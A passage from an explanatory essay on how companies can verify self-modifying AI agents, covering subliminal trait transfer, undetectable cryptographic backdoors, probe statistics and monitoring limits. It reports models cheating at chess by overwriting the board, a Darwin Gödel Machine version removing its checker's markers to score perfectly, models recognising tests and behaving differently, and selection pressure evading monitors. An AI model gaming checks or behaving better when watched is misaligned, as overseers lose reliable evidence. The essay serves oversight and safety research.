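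In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits that matter more for safety. They altered a Qwen model's activations so that it cheated in a chess game it could not win fairly, for instance by overwriting the board. They then trained three student models on 100,000 number lists from this teacher. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students, whose numbers came from unaltered or randomly altered teachers. Each student played only 64 games, but all three tried to cheat in at least half of theirs.

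Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, also trained only on numbers, answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on the others. In both experiments the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next number, which contain more information than the numbers themselves. A student trained on the numbers alone still learned the French rule, but this took 4.5 million lists, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

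A reviewer who read all of this training data would have found nothing but numbers.

The effect is usually much stronger if teacher and student share a base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained other models on its answers to unrelated questions. A Qwen student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A Nemotron student ended at 9.5%, about where it started, although Nemotron learned the task easily when trained on it directly. The proposed explanation is that if both models start with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any data tends to move the student toward the teacher.

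However, a shared base is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied number lists from models with 160 million parameters. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of the students showed the teacher's preference more strongly than every control student, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their original training data, 19% did so, and the median gain was 0.8 points. In a second set of experiments, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for text the students had written, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

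When a system trains on its own output, its teacher is an earlier version of itself, so the two always share a base. But the teacher must already have the trait, so subliminal learning seems more likely to carry an old fault forward than to create a new one. Subliminal learning could also undo a rollback. If a company restores a clean version of its model and then trains it on innocent-looking conversations from the drifted version, the fault may return.

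Traits can also last. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the base model, trained on numbers its predecessor had produced. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer, their students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers.

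### How far a reader can still foresee the effect

Some researchers doubt that subliminal learning is robust enough to matter much. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights. In the paper's tests, the effect disappeared when training adjusted all the student's weights. Later results count against this explanation. Feng and colleagues found that training all the weights also transfers the trait but needs far more data, and Tang and colleagues transferred a trait in a small model by training all its weights. Dubiński and colleagues leave open how much the effect matters in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied. The experiments also trained students to imitate a teacher, so they do not show how readily a trait would spread in a system that learns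 from rewards, as Cursor's Composer does.

It may be possible to predict or detect the transfer without understanding the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a trait transfers more readily if researchers can induce it by adding a direction to the model's activations (correlation 0.75). Tang and colleagues found a similar link but could no longer detect it after controlling for the strength of the teacher's own preference. According to *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), whether researchers can calculate the amount of transfer before training depends on where the hidden signal is in the system.

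*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) identified the hidden trait of nearly every trained student model from its weights alone. Tracing a trait to the training data responsible is less reliable. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) ranked number lists by their estimated influence on a student's favourite animal. For one Qwen model, removing the most influential lists worked well against a preference for dogs but less well against one for elephants. The most effective method overall compared the teacher model with teachers that preferred other animals, a comparison that is hard to set up without knowing the trait.

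The most practical remedy is to check where the training data came from. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) suggests tracking its origin and testing the model that produced it. An audit trail can support this by recording, for each weight update, which model version wrote each batch of data. If a company later finds a fault in one version, it can look up every later version that learned from that version's data.

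### Rice's theorem

Code is easier to read than weights, but our ability to predict what it will do is limited in general. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that every non-trivial property of the functions that programs compute is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some computable functions have it and others don't. It is undecidable if no program can correctly determine, for every program it is given, whether the function that program computes has the property. These functions include partial ones, which are undefined for inputs on which the program never stops.

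A refund program can illustrate the proof. Suppose a checker could determine, for any refund program, whether it would approve more than $1,000 for some order. For any program M, we could write a refund program that runs M and then, if M stops, approves $2,000. This program approves the refund exactly when M stops, so the checker could also determine whether M stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every M, so the checker cannot exist.

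The theorem rules out any single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but a particular edit may still be possible to verify. A checker can accept only the edits it can prove harmless and reject the rest, including many good ones, which is how the Gödel machine works. The theorem also depends on programs that may run forever. A language model with a limit on the length of its input and output always stops, so in principle someone could test every input. In practice there are far too many, since a model with 50,000 possible tokens can receive about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

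Restricting what an agent may change avoids much of the difficulty. If the shop's agent can only set its refund limit to a whole number of dollars from 0 to 50, a person can check all 51 settings. The shop can also send the agent's refunds through a fixed payment program that pays out at most $2,000 a day. Then no edit to the agent can push refunds above that daily limit, provided the agent can't alter the program or pay by another route.

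The shop can rely on this limit without foreseeing an edit's effect. But the agent can't learn to handle a day when $5,000 in refunds would be right, and the limit doesn't stop it from disclosing a customer's address.

### What 1,000 clean probes show

Where nobody can foresee a change's effect, the company has to rely on its probes. Suppose it runs 1,000 and finds no failures. If the agent fails on a share p of real tasks, and the probes are independent random draws from those tasks, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

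p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.30%

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the agent handles 100,000 tasks a day, it could fail about 300 times a day and still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 1,000 probes. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show this.

With no failures in n probes, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Lowering it to one failure a day would take about 300,000 probes without a failure. The bound also holds only if the company recognises every failure. If its judge catches only 80% of them, the bound rises to 0.37%, or about 370 failures a day. Running 1,000 different tasks helps more than running 100 tasks ten times each, because the repeats provide little information about tasks outside the hundred.

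Self-modification also limits what testing can show, because evidence about one version does not fully carry over to the next. If a system never changes, 300 clean batches of 1,000 probes lower the upper bound on its failure rate to one failure a day. If each batch tests a new version, that bound applies only to the average rate across all 300 versions. The newest version has passed just 1,000 probes, and on that evidence alone it could still be failing 300 times a day.

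A company can do much better by concentrating its probes on dangerous requests. In the earlier example, one customer in 5,000 asked for another customer's address, or 20 of the 100,000 daily tasks. If the company runs 1,000 varied probes of this kind without a failure, the bound of 0.3% applies to those 20 requests, giving at most 0.06 failures a day, or about one every 17 days. This works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, so the company also needs fresh probes from recent traffic.

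Monitoring can also check live tasks. If a monitor detects no failures in a day of 100,000 tasks, the upper bound for similar days is about three failures a day if it catches every failure, or about four if it catches 72% of them. But a live monitor finds a new kind of failure only after it has happened.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better probes may not detect a fault that somebody has hidden on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company builds in a backdoor. With a secret key, it can get any application approved by altering it slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

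Their most general construction works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses a digital signature, a string of digits that anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. The altered model gives the answer the company wants when an application contains a valid signature, and otherwise behaves normally. Testers without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. This guarantee does not cover testers who can look inside the model.

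Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for two simple types of model, a company can use the agreed training method and data and tamper only with the random numbers used in training, and a tester still can't efficiently distinguish the result from a model trained honestly. This holds even if the tester has the finished model, the data and those random numbers.

These results assume that testers have limited computing power, that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, and that a malicious trainer designs the backdoor deliberately. The proofs concern classifiers, and the result about inspecting a model's internals covers only particular training methods, none of them for large language models. An agent that drifts by accident is extremely unlikely to produce a signature scheme. The results therefore matter most when a company installs an update from someone it doesn't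 trust, and they might come to matter if a very capable model tried to hide something in its successor.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that an audit trail needs more than a record of a training run's random seeds, because tampered seeds look random. Someone other than the trainer has to supply the seeds, or several parties have to generate them together. They suggest combining this with a cryptographic proof that the agreed training method ran correctly. The proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and it does not help if the trainer also chooses the method.

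### Tests that the system can recognise

Representative tasks are of little use if the agent behaves differently because it is being tested. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that leading models can often tell a test from real use, and that some mention this in their reasoning. These findings alone do not show that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

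If it does, the effect can be large. Let r be the share of probes that the agent recognises, and let v_test and v_use be its violation rates when it believes it is in a test and in real use. The measured rate is then

v = r × v_test + (1 − r) × v_use

Suppose the agent recognises 80% of the probes and never breaks a rule in those, but breaks one in 1% of the others. The company then measures a rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the real rate. If the share of probes that the agent recognises rises from 50% to 90% in later versions, the measured rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. The agent seems to have improved, although it treats customers the same as before.

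An agent can also behave differently in a test without recognising that it is being tested. Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation students mentioned owls in 38 of 180 answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in none of 180 when the system prompt was empty. The simplest explanation, according to Vo and colleagues, is that the models had learned to express the preference only in the setting where they were trained. Nief and colleagues found a similar pattern in a student that preferred wolves. It mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under the training prompt and in 12.9% with no prompt. A company that tests its model without the live product's instructions, memory and tools could therefore miss a trait that its customers regularly see.

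Hidden probes address both problems. The company can mix test orders in with real ones, or replay recorded requests on a copy of the agent with a simulated payment system. How well this works depends on how closely the tests resemble real tasks. Let δ be the total variation distance between the distributions of everything the agent sees in tests and everything it sees in use. Its violation rates in the two settings can't differ by more than δ. If tests and real tasks were equally likely, the best possible guesser would correctly identify which one it was shown with probability (1 + δ)/2.

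If the best guesser is right 60% of the time, δ is therefore 0.2, and the violation rates could differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference of no more than 0.1 points would require a test in which the best guesser is right at most 50.05% of the time, and few tests are likely to be that realistic. These limits describe the worst case, though, and an agent that can sometimes spot a test may not behave any differently in it.

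Comparing the internal activations of two versions provides a separate check. Vo and colleagues could still detect the owl preference in the students' activations on all 20 questions with the empty prompt. That measurement used the original teachers, which an auditor looking for an unknown trait would not have. But the researchers also took the average difference in activations between a tenth-generation student and the base model, and added it to the base model's activations as it generated answers. The base model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, even with the empty prompt. An auditor could compute this difference from the two versions alone, though someone would still have to notice the owls in the answers. Such traces also fade when the training is more varied.

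### A fault that was there from the start

Suppose the shop's first agent gave a customer's address to anyone who claimed to be a courier, and nobody noticed before release. If every later version does the same, its distance from the baseline on these requests is zero, so the monitor raises no alert. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor failed in this way when it began with a model that was already misaligned.

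A fault can become more harmful even if the agent's behaviour does not change. A fault that affects one task in 10,000 causes, on average, one failure every 100 days at 100 tasks a day, but ten failures a day at 100,000 tasks a day. New tools can also increase the harm. An agent that follows instructions hidden in customers' emails may only write strange replies at first, but the same fault can be very expensive once the agent can send money.

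The best remedy is to test the baseline against written rules as well as using it for comparison. Because the baseline stays fixed, the company can keep accumulating evidence about it after release, adding probes until it has the 300,000 it needs to bring the bound down to one failure a day. When somebody discovers a new kind of failure, the company can test the old baseline for that too. If the baseline fails, every version that descends from it needs the same test. These tests can't prove that the baseline is acceptable, since the rules may leave something out, but they let the company correct its first judgement.

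### Whether alarms come in time

An alarm prevents harm only if detection and response are complete before the harm occurs. If the agent emails a customer's card details to a stranger, the harm is immediate, so an alarm based on later probe results can't prevent it.

For slower harm, the effect of the delay is easy to estimate. In the earlier cumulative sum example, the violation rate jumped from 2% to 4%, and the alarm came at about the fourth batch. With one batch a day and 100,000 tasks a day, customers would experience about 8,000 additional violations before the alarm. Running a batch every hour would reduce this to about 330. The company could also keep daily batches but give the new version to only 1% of its customers until it has passed enough of them. The new version would then cause about 80 additional violations over the four days.

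Cursor's training cycle takes about five hours, which allows 4.8 updates a day. If a team of human reviewers needed two days to review one update carefully, it would fall behind by 4.3 updates a day and have about 130 unreviewed updates after a month. Enough teams working in parallel could stop the backlog from growing, but the version in use would still be nine or ten updates ahead of the last reviewed one.

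*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on the Chinese company MiniMax's models, describes a system in which the M2.7 model debugs code and adjusts configurations for its own further development. The company says the model does 30% to 50% of the daily work. Researchers set the goals and review the major decisions, and the model can continue limited analysis on its own between reviews. Reviewers have more to read as a model does more of this work, though the report does not show that changes are made faster than they can be reviewed.

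Companies can update more slowly. If one team needs two days for each review, releasing a version every two days lets the reviews keep up. However, good repairs also wait, and each release combines about ten of the old five-hour updates, which may make it harder to review. A company can delay only updates to the most consequential components and let the agent update product descriptions freely. Irreversible actions still need a check beforehand.

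### When the monitored score decides what survives

The premises about probes and tests are harder to defend if the same score also determines which changes are kept. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 updates, of which 20 are harmful, and a gate's tests catch 95% of the harmful ones. The gate rejects 19 and accepts one. This is a real benefit, because harmful updates fall from 2% of those proposed to about 0.1% of those accepted.

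But if the company's monitor then runs the same tests, it will probably miss the remaining harmful update, because the gate accepted that update for passing them. Apart from random variation, the monitor is as likely to pass a harmful accepted update as a safe one, so a pass is no evidence either way. A different set of tests that also catches 95% of harmful updates, but misses different ones, would probably catch that update.

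Repeated selection makes this worse. If the agent keeps proposing variants of rejected updates, more of those that pass will have faults the tests can't detect. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine went further and got a perfect score by removing the markers its checker relied on. Learning from ratings can have a similar effect. In one case from Shao and colleagues, a medical agent's memory contained answers that had earned good feedback. When a user said they had been shot, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

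Tallam argues that the pressure also shifts towards the parts of a system that people monitor least. If the shop checks every edit to its agent's instructions but not the agent's notes, a rule that would fail the check can persist as a note and have much the same effect. The agent's behaviour would then change even though its instructions looked stable.

A company can protect its monitor by never using some of its probes to decide whether a change persists. Each time a hidden probe set is used for that decision, information about it leaks into the selection process. A pass or fail reveals at most one bit, so 1,000 decisions could reveal up to 1,000 bits, while four reviews a year reveal at most four. The company should therefore use its best hidden probes rarely, replace them from time to time, and report only an overall pass or fail.

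Another option is to let the evaluator improve along with the agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which does this to avoid the usual reliance on a fixed test staying valid as the agent improves. A changing evaluator is harder to exploit, but it brings back the problems of a changing judge and could drift together with the agent. The company would still need some fixed cases with answers that people have checked.

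### The weaker conclusion

With a clean record and a quiet monitor, the shop can't show that its agent is safe in general, but it can support a narrower statement:

- With 95% confidence, version 60 breaks a written rule in less than 0.3% of tasks like those in the probe set, under the conditions of the test.
- The shop has a record of every change to the agent's own files since version 41, and it can restore those files to any earlier version.
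- The agent can't pay out more than $2,000 in refunds in a day.

The claim about violations depends on realistic probes and a reliable judge, and it applies only until the agent next changes. It doesn't need an acceptable baseline, because the shop counts broken rules directly. The claim about earlier versions doesn't require anyone to predict what an edit will do. The limit on refunds holds even if the agent recognises every test, as long as the payment program stays out of the agent's reach.

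Whether this is enough depends on what the agent can do. It may well be enough for a refund agent, since the shop can afford to lose $2,000 and can correct most other mistakes. For an agent that handles 100,000 hospital cases a day, a bound of 0.3% would allow up to 300 serious errors a day, so the hospital would need far more evidence, or a doctor to approve the agent's decisions before they take effect.
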